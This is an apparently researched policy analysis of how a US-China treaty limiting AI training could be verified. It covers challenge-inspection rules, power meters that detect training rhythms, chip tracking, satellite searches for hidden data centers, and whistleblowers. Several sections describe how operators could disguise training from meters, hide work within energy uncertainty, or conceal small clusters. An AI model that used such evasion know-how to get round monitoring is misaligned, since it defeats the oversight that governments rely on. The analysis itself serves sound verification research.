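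Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, neither can vote, and any nine of the other 39 members can let the inspection go ahead by abstaining. Preparations continue while the council deliberates. The suspected country has never had a veto, although no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

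The rule depends on having members with no direct stake in the dispute, and a council of two has none. If the United States accused China, neither could vote, so nobody could stop even a plainly abusive request. Letting both vote would not help, because blocking a request would take both votes (three quarters of two, rounded up), and the country that requested the inspection would hardly vote against it. A two-member council therefore has to either give the accused country a veto or let every request go ahead.

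### What could replace the veto

The obvious replacement is an automatic right for each country to demand a fixed number of visits a year, without a vote, to any site it suspects. Refusing a visit would itself be a violation. New START gave the United States and Russia a similar right. Each could choose the bases for its 18 annual inspections without the other's consent, but only from the declared list.

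The quota would partly serve the purpose of the CWC's vote. A country with 20 visits a year has a reason to save them for its best leads, and the host knows the most disruption it will face. But a country could still use all 20 on the bases it was most curious about. The two governments could adopt the CWC's practice of reviewing each visit afterward, in which the council considers whether the accuser abused its right and whether it should pay some of the cost. They might well deadlock in that review, but the visit would already have taken place.

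Twenty visits a year would be far too few to search a country. Suppose American intelligence believed that China had one hidden data center in one of 200 buildings but didn't know which. Visiting 20 at random would give a 10 percent chance of finding it that year, even if the chips weren't moved. If better intelligence cut the list to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50 percent. China could lower it again by running heavy power lines to a few empty warehouses so that the Americans would waste visits on them. The parties might agree not to count a visit against the quota if the host had no good explanation for what had looked suspicious.

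Alternatively, the United States and China could appoint a panel of, say, nine experts from other countries, with seven votes needed to stop a request. This would restore a check on abusive requests without giving the accused country a veto. However, the two governments would have to find nine people they both considered neutral, and the accuser might need to show the panel intelligence it would rather not share with anyone.

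Both countries have accepted a similar change in how trade disputes are settled. Before 1995, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States was a founding member, and China joined in 2001.

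A government can disable a procedure by blocking the appointments it depends on. From 2017, the United States refused to approve new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few left to hear new cases. A losing government could then leave a dispute unresolved by appealing. The MIRI draft could be obstructed in the same way, since both sides must approve the inspectors and the council appoints the technical body's director by consensus. An automatic right to inspect would be worth little if the host could reject every inspector. To prevent this, the two countries would have to agree on a list of inspectors in advance, give up the right to object once a request came in, and keep the old list in force whenever they failed to agree on a new one.

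## Whether meters would reveal forbidden training at a declared site

Challenge inspections would let each country see inside a few suspected buildings a year, but declared data centers need daily monitoring, and instruments would do most of it. The least intrusive instrument is a power meter, which the inspecting country could own and clamp around a supply cable without touching the operator's chips or software. The meter is useful only if inspectors can tell from its readings whether the operator is running forbidden training or the inference it declared.

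### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and then they all stop to share and combine their results before the next step. They draw much less power while communicating than while calculating. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for equipment to smooth out these swings, an H100's power use falls by 80 percent almost instantly when it switches to communicating. Because the chips work nearly in lockstep, their swings add up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, during which the whole data center's power use jumped by tens of megawatts.

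The cycle often repeats about once a second. Ko and Zhu (2025) note in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* that reports on grid disturbances have linked AI data centers to oscillations near that rate.

During inference, power use doesn't rise and fall in sync across servers as it does during training. A server running a chatbot handles many requests together, but requests join and leave the batch at every step, and different servers don't have to wait for each other. Across a data center, their fluctuations combine into something like noise. If an analyst breaks the power readings down by frequency, training shows up as a narrow peak and inference as a broad hump.

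The peak moves, however. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated processor or congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. Some runs also cycle much more slowly. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of H100 training jobs whose swings repeated at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds.

### A test on simulated data centers

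Kimpson, Baker and Graham report the most direct test of the idea so far in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). They simulated the power use of a data center in which one large training run accounted for 90 percent of the peak power and several small training jobs shared the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same data center with inference in place of the large run. They borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint tone as its pitch drifts. The technique scores each five-minute recording by how strongly such a tone stands out, and they set the alarm so that only 1 percent of the recordings without the large run triggered it.

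When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96 percent of runs, even if the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift. The meter needs to take only two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to about a third.

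Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a run, and most of them barely helped. The best disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. But a forbidden run would last for weeks or months, so inspectors can combine the evidence from many recordings. Over a full day, the method caught 87 percent of the runs that used the best disguise, with the alarm set to go off falsely on about 0.1 percent of days.

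Hiding also took more computing. In small training experiments, the best disguise needed 93 percent more to reach the same result. With that increase, a run of 10^26 FLOP that would normally take 100 days on 29,000 H100s would take 193 days, or would need 56,000 H100s to finish in 100. Another disguise needed 267 percent more computing and was less effective, as the method caught every such run within six hours.

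Kimpson and colleagues calculated that their test would probably never catch most of the 13 percent of runs that went undetected for the day, however long it ran. Cankaya points out that a government can also rehearse in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment. A careful cheater might therefore be harder to catch than the average run in the simulation.

All these detection rates come from synthetic data. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) shows the rhythm in recordings from actual training, where power dips as the chips wait for each other. But nobody has published a test of the method on a real data center with an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of their simulation on published measurements. They built the inference half from what is known about how chatbot servers schedule their work, and they have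 not checked it against real recordings. That matters most for the false-alarm rate, which depends on what innocent sites look like. Their estimates of how much hiding the rhythm would hamper training come from a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

The simulation also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is partly inference and which a treaty would need to catch. The method searches for rhythms between about one cycle every three seconds and 1.7 cycles a second, so it would miss the slowest of the H100 jobs above. Inspectors could search for slower rhythms with longer recordings.

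Ordinary engineering may be a bigger problem for inspectors than deliberate disguise. Large power swings can damage generators and other grid equipment, so data centers have reason to smooth them out. With the batteries and filters that *EasyRider* proposes for each rack, the grid would see only a gradual change over tens of seconds, and so would a meter at the edge of the site. To detect the original swings, inspectors would have to place their meters between the batteries and the chips. If the batteries are in the racks, the meters must be there too, which rules out the least intrusive option of metering only at the site's edge.

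### Measurements on real chips

Other researchers have measured real hardware, though only at close range. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their software could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including for models new to it.

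They then tested four disguises, which reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The software detected at least 99 percent of training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, rising to at least 98 percent after they added a rule aimed at that disguise. The improvement is encouraging, but they already knew what to look for when they added the rule.

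Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took one reading a second of power, temperature, memory use and similar measures from the sensors already built into nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. It caught 43 to 87 percent of training hidden by the hardest disguises when it had not seen those disguises before. When disguised training was spread over several chips, it caught at least 99.6 percent, which is probably the more relevant figure because forbidden runs would use thousands of chips.

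The operator's own software reports the readings from built-in sensors, so the operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chips have tamper-resistant readouts, which the manufacturers would have to provide. An outside probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that it requires physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent monitoring presence at the site.

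In November, Kimpson tried a different approach on an H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). He gave the software recordings of the work the operator had declared and had it flag anything else, rather than teaching it to recognize training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

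That result is impressive for one chip but would be hard to scale up. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 250,000 false alarms a day. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single false alarm, and the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Inspectors would presumably respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, since a large run needs many chips, but nobody has tested that.

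The alarm in this system also responds to any undeclared work, not only training. Undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI set it off almost continuously. The operator would therefore have to declare every kind of work on the site, and inspectors would have to record each kind on the operator's own machines. Kimpson found that inspectors would need to witness these recordings, because training mixed into them could blind the monitor without any outward sign. Inspectors would also need to return on several days, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

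### How much computing an energy reading can miss

Even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to enforce a training threshold, because the agreement would allow runs below it. Those runs also produce a rhythm in the meter readings, so an inspector who sees that rhythm still has to find out how large the run is.

Total energy use looks like a natural way to measure this, since every operation takes some energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much it can establish. The meter shows only a total:

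energy used = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The overhead is what the machine draws without computing anything. The difficulty is that operations vary greatly in cost. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a range from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, mostly depending on the number format. Even within a single format, the cost varied by a factor of two with the data. So an honest operator's energy use could fall anywhere within a wide range, and the width of that range determines how much a dishonest one could hide:

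most hidden work = (uncertainty about declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The researchers express hidden work as a fraction of all the computing the machine could have done in the declared format. If inspectors have a power meter and can confirm the number format, the upper limit on hidden work is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. This worst case may not be achievable, but the researchers hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity in an experiment. A power meter alone is therefore close to useless for enforcing a threshold.

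Inspectors can lower the limit to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware, which lets them measure the resources it should use. But this works only if they also know how fast the operator's chips were running, which nobody can yet check reliably. With further assumptions about the overhead and the kind of work that a cheater would hide, the limit falls to 0.059.

Whether even 0.059 is good enough depends on the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and gave no figure for a whole data center. If the same fraction held at a declared site with 100,000 H100s, hidden work could use the equivalent of 5,900 chips running at peak speed. Those chips would need about 200 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about two days for 10^24, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

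### Seventy-three false alarms a year

Suppose the two countries declare 200 data centers between them and judge each one every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent:

200 sites × 365 days × 0.001 = 73 false alarms a year

Two hundred sites is plausible for a deal that covers only large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate, which it describes as a likely undercount, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts. A stricter agreement would cover far more sites, and 5,000 sites would produce about five false alarms a day.

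The rate of 0.1 percent is a target. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, 3 of 2,000 innocent days triggered false alarms. That rate, 0.15 percent, would mean about 110 false alarms a year at 200 sites. Because this estimate rests on only three alarms, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 320 a year. Judging whole days would still produce far fewer false alarms than reacting to each five-minute recording. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate per recording, the 200 sites would produce 576 false alarms every day.

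The calculation assumes that inspectors restart the test each morning. They could reduce false alarms by letting each test run longer, but a forbidden training run that began after months of readings from permitted work would then take longer to detect.

Chance false alarms would be fairly easy to deal with because they would rarely recur. If each day's result were independent, a site would have false alarms on two consecutive days only about once in 14 years across all 200 sites. Permitted work with a regular rhythm is a bigger problem because it could trigger the alarm every day. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of load that only resembled training, including chatbot requests that arrived in regular bursts, and their software labeled at least 97 percent of the recordings of each kind as training. They also found that power management in a real A100 chip produced a slow rhythm.

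The joint commission would have to resolve these cases. Its engineers could start by asking the operator what was running and checking the answer against the operator's job records. They could also keep a list of rhythms known to be harmless at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors. They would need access to the site's hardware to compile the list, and each entry would make it possible to miss forbidden training with the same rhythm. If the records didn't resolve a case, the engineers would need to rerun some of the day's work or send someone to attach a probe.

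If an agreement gave inspectors only a meter outside the building, they could not resolve the alarms it raised. But they would not need to visit the site for every alarm. If each country had half of the sites, it would face about 36 false alarms a year, twice the 18 annual inspections that New START allowed. The two countries would have to resolve most of them by exchanging records. Those records could reveal who a company's customers are or what its researchers are working on, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on what the commission could see.

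Washington and Beijing would also need to agree on what an alarm means. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under the IAEA's rules, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not show that anyone broke the agreement. They might find that distinction hard to maintain if news of the first alarm leaked to the press.

### What the inference is for

At best, a power meter can show that a site is doing inference, but not whether copies of a model are answering customers' questions or designing the model's successor.

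The MIRI draft mostly leaves this problem aside. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their framework focused on preventing training. They recognized that if an AI could do much of the work of AI development, it could find better algorithms quickly enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. Scher and colleagues proposed stopping before anyone trained such a system, and they thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon.

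A year later, nobody has adopted it, and the problem is harder to ignore because models already do some AI research work. Kimpson and colleagues disclose that they used Claude Opus 5 and other models to write and debug the code for their power measurement study. If a ban on large training runs began now, companies could still use these models to look for better algorithms.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the draft backs up its limits on chips with restrictions on research, some of which would be banned and some monitored. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But as models do more of the research, secret projects could need fewer people, and a project with 20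 people is easier to hide than one with 2,000.

### Taps, reruns and inspectors

To learn what inference is for, someone or something has to examine the data. The most promising source is network taps, the cable-mounted devices that produce the hashes in Cankaya's design. They would capture enough to identify every use of a model, along with the machine and time. This would cover both training and inference, and inspectors could later check samples against whatever rules the two countries had agreed on.

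In principle, taps expose very little because only hashes leave the building, but the operator would have to allow a rival's equipment on the cables that carry its most valuable models. Cankaya proposes giving the operator a copy of everything a tap sends out, to check for stolen data. The site would also need guards or cameras to watch who came in and which devices they handled, and sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals. Baker and colleagues add that some taps could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

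Rerunning a sample of the declared work shows whether the operator described it accurately, but it can't show what else the chips did. Inspectors need taps or energy measurements for that. A rerun also requires the operator to put real models, code and customer data into a shared cluster, so a leak could be very damaging. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides verify such a data center together and design it to keep the inputs private during computation.

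Human inspectors would see the least data. They would learn the site's layout, the number and type of chips, and perhaps something about the suppliers, but they would not need to look at any model or conversation. They could trace a cable, check that a meter was working or witness a reference recording. They could not replace the instruments, because they could not tell by looking at a rack whether it was training a model. But the instruments would depend on inspectors to check that each meter was on the right cable.

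None of this technology is ready for use between rival governments. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until researchers made substantial progress. The 2026 studies are a good start on power sensors, but they rely on small numbers of chips or on simulations. Of these options, only taps with reruns could address AI research done by AI, and they would also need a rule for the software to apply. Code that speeds up a training run can look much like other code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately leaves the boundary of restricted research undefined, and the two governments would have to agree on one before any device could check for such research.

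## How large an undeclared data center could stay hidden

Meters and taps work only at declared sites. Whether a deal also needs inspections elsewhere depends on the smallest hidden site that outsiders can reliably find and on how long a site just below that size would take to finish a forbidden training run.

### What satellites can show

AI chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and much of the cooling equipment sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, work out how these signs become harder to see as a site gets smaller.

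By one estimate, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. The figure is closer to 14 megawatts when servers and cooling are fully counted. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they would need rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which would look unusual from above because such equipment normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

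A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like those on two in five American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts and might fail below that. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single study of a data-center classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier detected every site in its sample above 10 megawatts. The sample included only four smaller sites, the largest drawing 3.2 megawatts, and the classifier missed them all. The sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range.

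The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a less hopeful assessment of the chances of finding even large sites. It used commercial satellite photographs to follow the construction of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and to identify equipment at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. The photographs were useful for checking companies' claims. In April 2025, the company building the Ajman site announced that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

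In both cases, though, the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists study found that such photographs are poorly suited to locating data centers from scratch. Even sites of 50 to 100 megawatts may have buildings too generic to pick out.

These findings are compatible, because recognizing a data center in a photograph is easier than searching a country for one. A search also produces false alarms. If software scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have 1,000 sites to rule out.

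Governments have better satellites than public researchers and can combine photographs with other intelligence, so they may well find smaller sites than Clymer's classifier could. Commercial heat-sensing satellites are also improving, though the Federation of American Scientists study left their use on data centers to future research. But the 10-megawatt limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that with active concealment, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say they have not investigated concealment in much depth, so this range is very uncertain.

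Heat limits how large a hidden site can be, so the computing it can hold grows as newer chips do more with the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, puts this improvement at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 41,000 three years later. China's hidden sites might lag behind this trend if they relied on older or less efficient chips.

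### Power records and signals

Electricity records offer another way to search, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night and most commercial buildings don't. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

At 100 H100-equivalents, the load is about 100 kilowatts, and millions of American businesses are in the same general range.

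The United States can't read a Chinese utility's records unless China shares them, and a government running a covert program could falsify what it shared. Power lines are harder to fake, and Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite photographs show the transmission lines that feed smelters and desalination plants. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data center. This would be a large undertaking, and it would work only for sites that needed such lines.

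Intercepted communications probably help less. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, but most of it stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the data center, so they can help confirm a suspicion about one site but can't be used to search a whole country.

Scher and colleagues rated the main methods by how useful they would be for checking another country's declarations:

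| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | very | very | somewhat | no rating | no rating |
| Power monitoring | very | very | no rating | no rating | no rating |
| Chip supply records | very | very | very | very | very |
| Inspections | very | very | very | very | somewhat |
| Human intelligence and interviews | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
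| Whistleblowers | very | very | very | very | very |

These ratings are judgments, and not everyone shares them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They put more trust in whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. But both groups expect remote sensing to be of little use against small sites, so finding those would depend on sales records and human sources.

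### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the world's advanced AI chips, so monitors could follow the chips from the start. Most data centers have nothing to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the power data centers used when they wrote.

Inspectors could look for chips already sold in the records of chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and of server manufacturers. Scher and colleagues think even a classified government program probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. They also think foreign inspectors could check samples of these records without seeing all of them.

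The research group Epoch AI has done part of this work from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but located the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with more money and legal powers could locate far more. Still, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that some American sites are too obscure to find this way, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. The job would be harder in China, where companies and officials publish less.

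Epoch had not traced the other 4.5 million chips to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A million chips is a very high upper bound. Colossus, one of the largest training sites in operation, has about 200,000. Anyone is unlikely to hide five times that many in one place, but a million chips could be split across 200 sites of 5,000 each. The number is especially uncertain for China because outsiders can only estimate how many chips it produces and how many are smuggled in. Scher and colleagues estimate the smuggled total at 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

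The bound may be too low because it assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden. A company known to own 500,000 chips could lend 5,000 to its government, and public estimates of its holdings would hardly change. Once the company had declared its chips and inspectors could check a sample in person, they would be more likely to notice the loan. But a hidden site of 5,000 chips would hold only one in every 4,000 of the world's supply, so the count would have to be very accurate.

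If the parties reliably tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden program could never grow beyond the chips it had when the agreement began, and it would shrink as those chips broke. The search for undeclared chips would then be a single large task at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible while so few factories can make these chips. They do not examine how each country would confirm that the other was honestly tracking its own factories' output.

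### People who might talk

A secret data center also needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. The credits probably leave out many others who would know something, such as the people who built and maintained the data centers.

The formula for finding missing chips also shows roughly how the number of people on a project affects its chance of being reported. Suppose each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is then 39 percent for a project with 500 people and 2 percent for one with 20.

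Those chances are invented, and real ones could be much lower. A government would choose loyal people for a secret program and watch them closely. A technician might install servers without learning that the site was undeclared. To help employees recognize a false declaration, Baker and colleagues suggest letting them confidentially see some of what their employer has declared. They also suggest regular meetings between employees and the other side's representatives, which would make it harder for a state to silence employees. But inspectors can only meet people they already know about, and a covert program would try to hide its staff.

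Money might persuade some people to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects whistleblowers' anonymity and gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement might produce no penalties to share, in which case the two governments would have to pay the rewards themselves.

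The same paper suggests that leaders publicly declare that secret AI work is a serious offense, even for someone acting on a superior's orders. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all the agency's employees to report any activities outside its legal charter. A similar order from Trump or Xi might make it harder to recruit for a hidden program. It would be weaker as evidence that no such program existed, because a leader who had approved one could still give the order.

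Interviews might catch people who would never volunteer information. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to interview staff at the sites they visit. People with something to hide would have to keep their accounts consistent, but lie detectors can't reliably expose them.

Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic about whistleblowers because they think governments would sign a strict agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. Some people inside a secret program would presumably share that worry. The argument is weaker for a modest deal that the two governments signed mainly to limit each other.

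Insiders have exposed secret programs before, but sometimes very late. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs taken inside. By then, Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for almost 20 years. Israel later kidnapped him and imprisoned him for 18 years. A treaty could offer a whistleblower a safer route, but an engineer in China or the United States would still have to decide whether to help a rival power.

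Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear. That seems fair. A program would be cheap and might expose a site that satellites could not find, but a lack of reports would not be strong evidence that no site existed.

### What 5,000 hidden chips could train

Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. This is consistent with the 10-megawatt limit for satellites and falls in the range that Clymer's sample did not cover.

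At 10^15 operations per second per chip, 5,000 chips can perform 5 × 10^18 operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, 10^26 in about 230 days and 10^27 in more than six years. At 40 percent of peak speed, which is more realistic, each total would take two and a half times as long.

| Size of run | One site at peak speed | One site at 40 percent | Twenty linked sites at 40 percent |
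|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 days | 5.8 days | 9 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 days | 58 days | 3.8 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 230 days | 1.6 years | 38 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 years | 16 years | 1 year |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The single site could do that much computation in 23 days at 40 percent of its peak speed.

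The last column follows an example from Scher and Thiergart in which a state trains one model across 20 hidden sites with 100,000 chips in total, and the separation adds 30 percent to the cost. The table treats this as 30 percent more computing. Scher and Thiergart chose the figure for illustration, and the real increase could be quite different. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centers, but it connected them with its own very fast network, which it did not need to hide.

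Using more sites also gives the other side more chances to find one. If each site had a 10 percent chance of discovery in a year, and the chances were independent, the other side would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. Finding one might not reveal the rest, but it would prove that the government had cheated, and the other side would start searching for more.

Better algorithms would let a hidden data center train a given model faster without making the site more visible to satellites. Scher and Thiergart assume a threefold improvement each year, based on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a model that would take the single site 16 years to train today would take about 21 months if training began two years from now, and about seven months if it began three years from now.

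A cheater would therefore finish soonest by waiting about 2.6 years and then training for 11 months, which would produce the model in three and a half years instead of 16. The 2024 estimate could be too low for the coming years, since AI now does a growing share of the research. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the wait and the training together would take two years.

An agreement might slow this progress by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. But the paper cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, a scale of computing it calls effectively undetectable.

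Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to test which were worth using. A hidden site of 5,000 chips would suit those tests well, even if it were too small for the final training run.

### How the threshold changes the search

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its training threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. To reach the threshold within a year, a cheater would need roughly:

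- 80 chips for 10^24 FLOP
- 800 chips for 10^25
- 8,000 chips for 10^26
- 80,000 chips for 10^27

A government willing to take two years would need half as many.

Researchers have proposed thresholds across most of this range. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP. *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets it at 10^25, and *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27.

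With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a hidden site of 5,000 chips would hardly matter at first. In a year it could complete a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, much less than the same government could do openly at a declared site. A hidden site would matter if it had 80,000 chips, which would draw at least 80 megawatts. A government might manage to hide a site that large, but it would be taking a large risk. The other side would probably have few suspected sites of that size to investigate, so it would need few inspections.

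Inspections would probably add the most at around 10^26 FLOP. A site with 8,000 chips is close to the smallest that satellites can detect, but an inspection would show what it was, and the operator would have trouble removing that many servers before the inspectors arrived.

At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would be looking for a site with 800 chips that draws about a megawatt and has cooling equipment like a hospital's. Far too many buildings would fit that description for inspectors to visit them all, whatever annual number of inspections the two countries agreed on. They would need a tip from an informant or a discrepancy in the sales records to know where to look.

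At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, even a good tip might not be enough for inspectors to catch a hidden site. Eighty chips fit in ten servers weighing about 1.3 tonnes in total, which a single truck could take away within hours. The MIRI draft gives 24 hours' notice of an inspection, so the operator would have time to move them unless someone was already watching the exits. An agreement this strict has to rely mainly on accounting for nearly every chip before anyone can hide it.

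The draft by Scher and colleagues would have governments register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to the draft's limit of 16, within two years. Each deadline is about how long a cluster of that size would need, at peak speed, to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. The schedule is sensible for chips whose owners report them or whose sales left a record, but it does nothing about a stockpile that a government has deliberately concealed.

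A high threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold each year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would need to drop to about 10^26 within two years. A hidden site would then need only about 9,000 chips to matter, down from 80,000, and satellites can't reliably detect a site that small. A deal with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP could therefore start without inspections of undeclared sites, but it would probably need them within about two years.

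## How inspections of suspected sites have worked in past treaties

A right to inspect undeclared sites helps only if governments are willing to use it, and under past treaties they seldom have been. No country has demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments asked to open suspected nuclear sites have often refused or stalled. Inspectors gained the most access in Iraq after 1991, where the United States and its allies were prepared to bomb the country if it kept them out.

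### The chemical weapons record since 1997

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its 193 member countries. No member requested a challenge inspection between April 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reported in early 2026 that no member had yet requested one, and no request has come to light since.

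Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have often suspected violations. In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England, and later killed a British woman. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia, and laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent in his samples. Russia and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) discussed a technical visit but could not agree on its terms (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). When 45 countries asked Russia for an explanation in October 2021, it sent a 235-page document that attacked their letter and some of Navalny's colleagues, according to RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step*.

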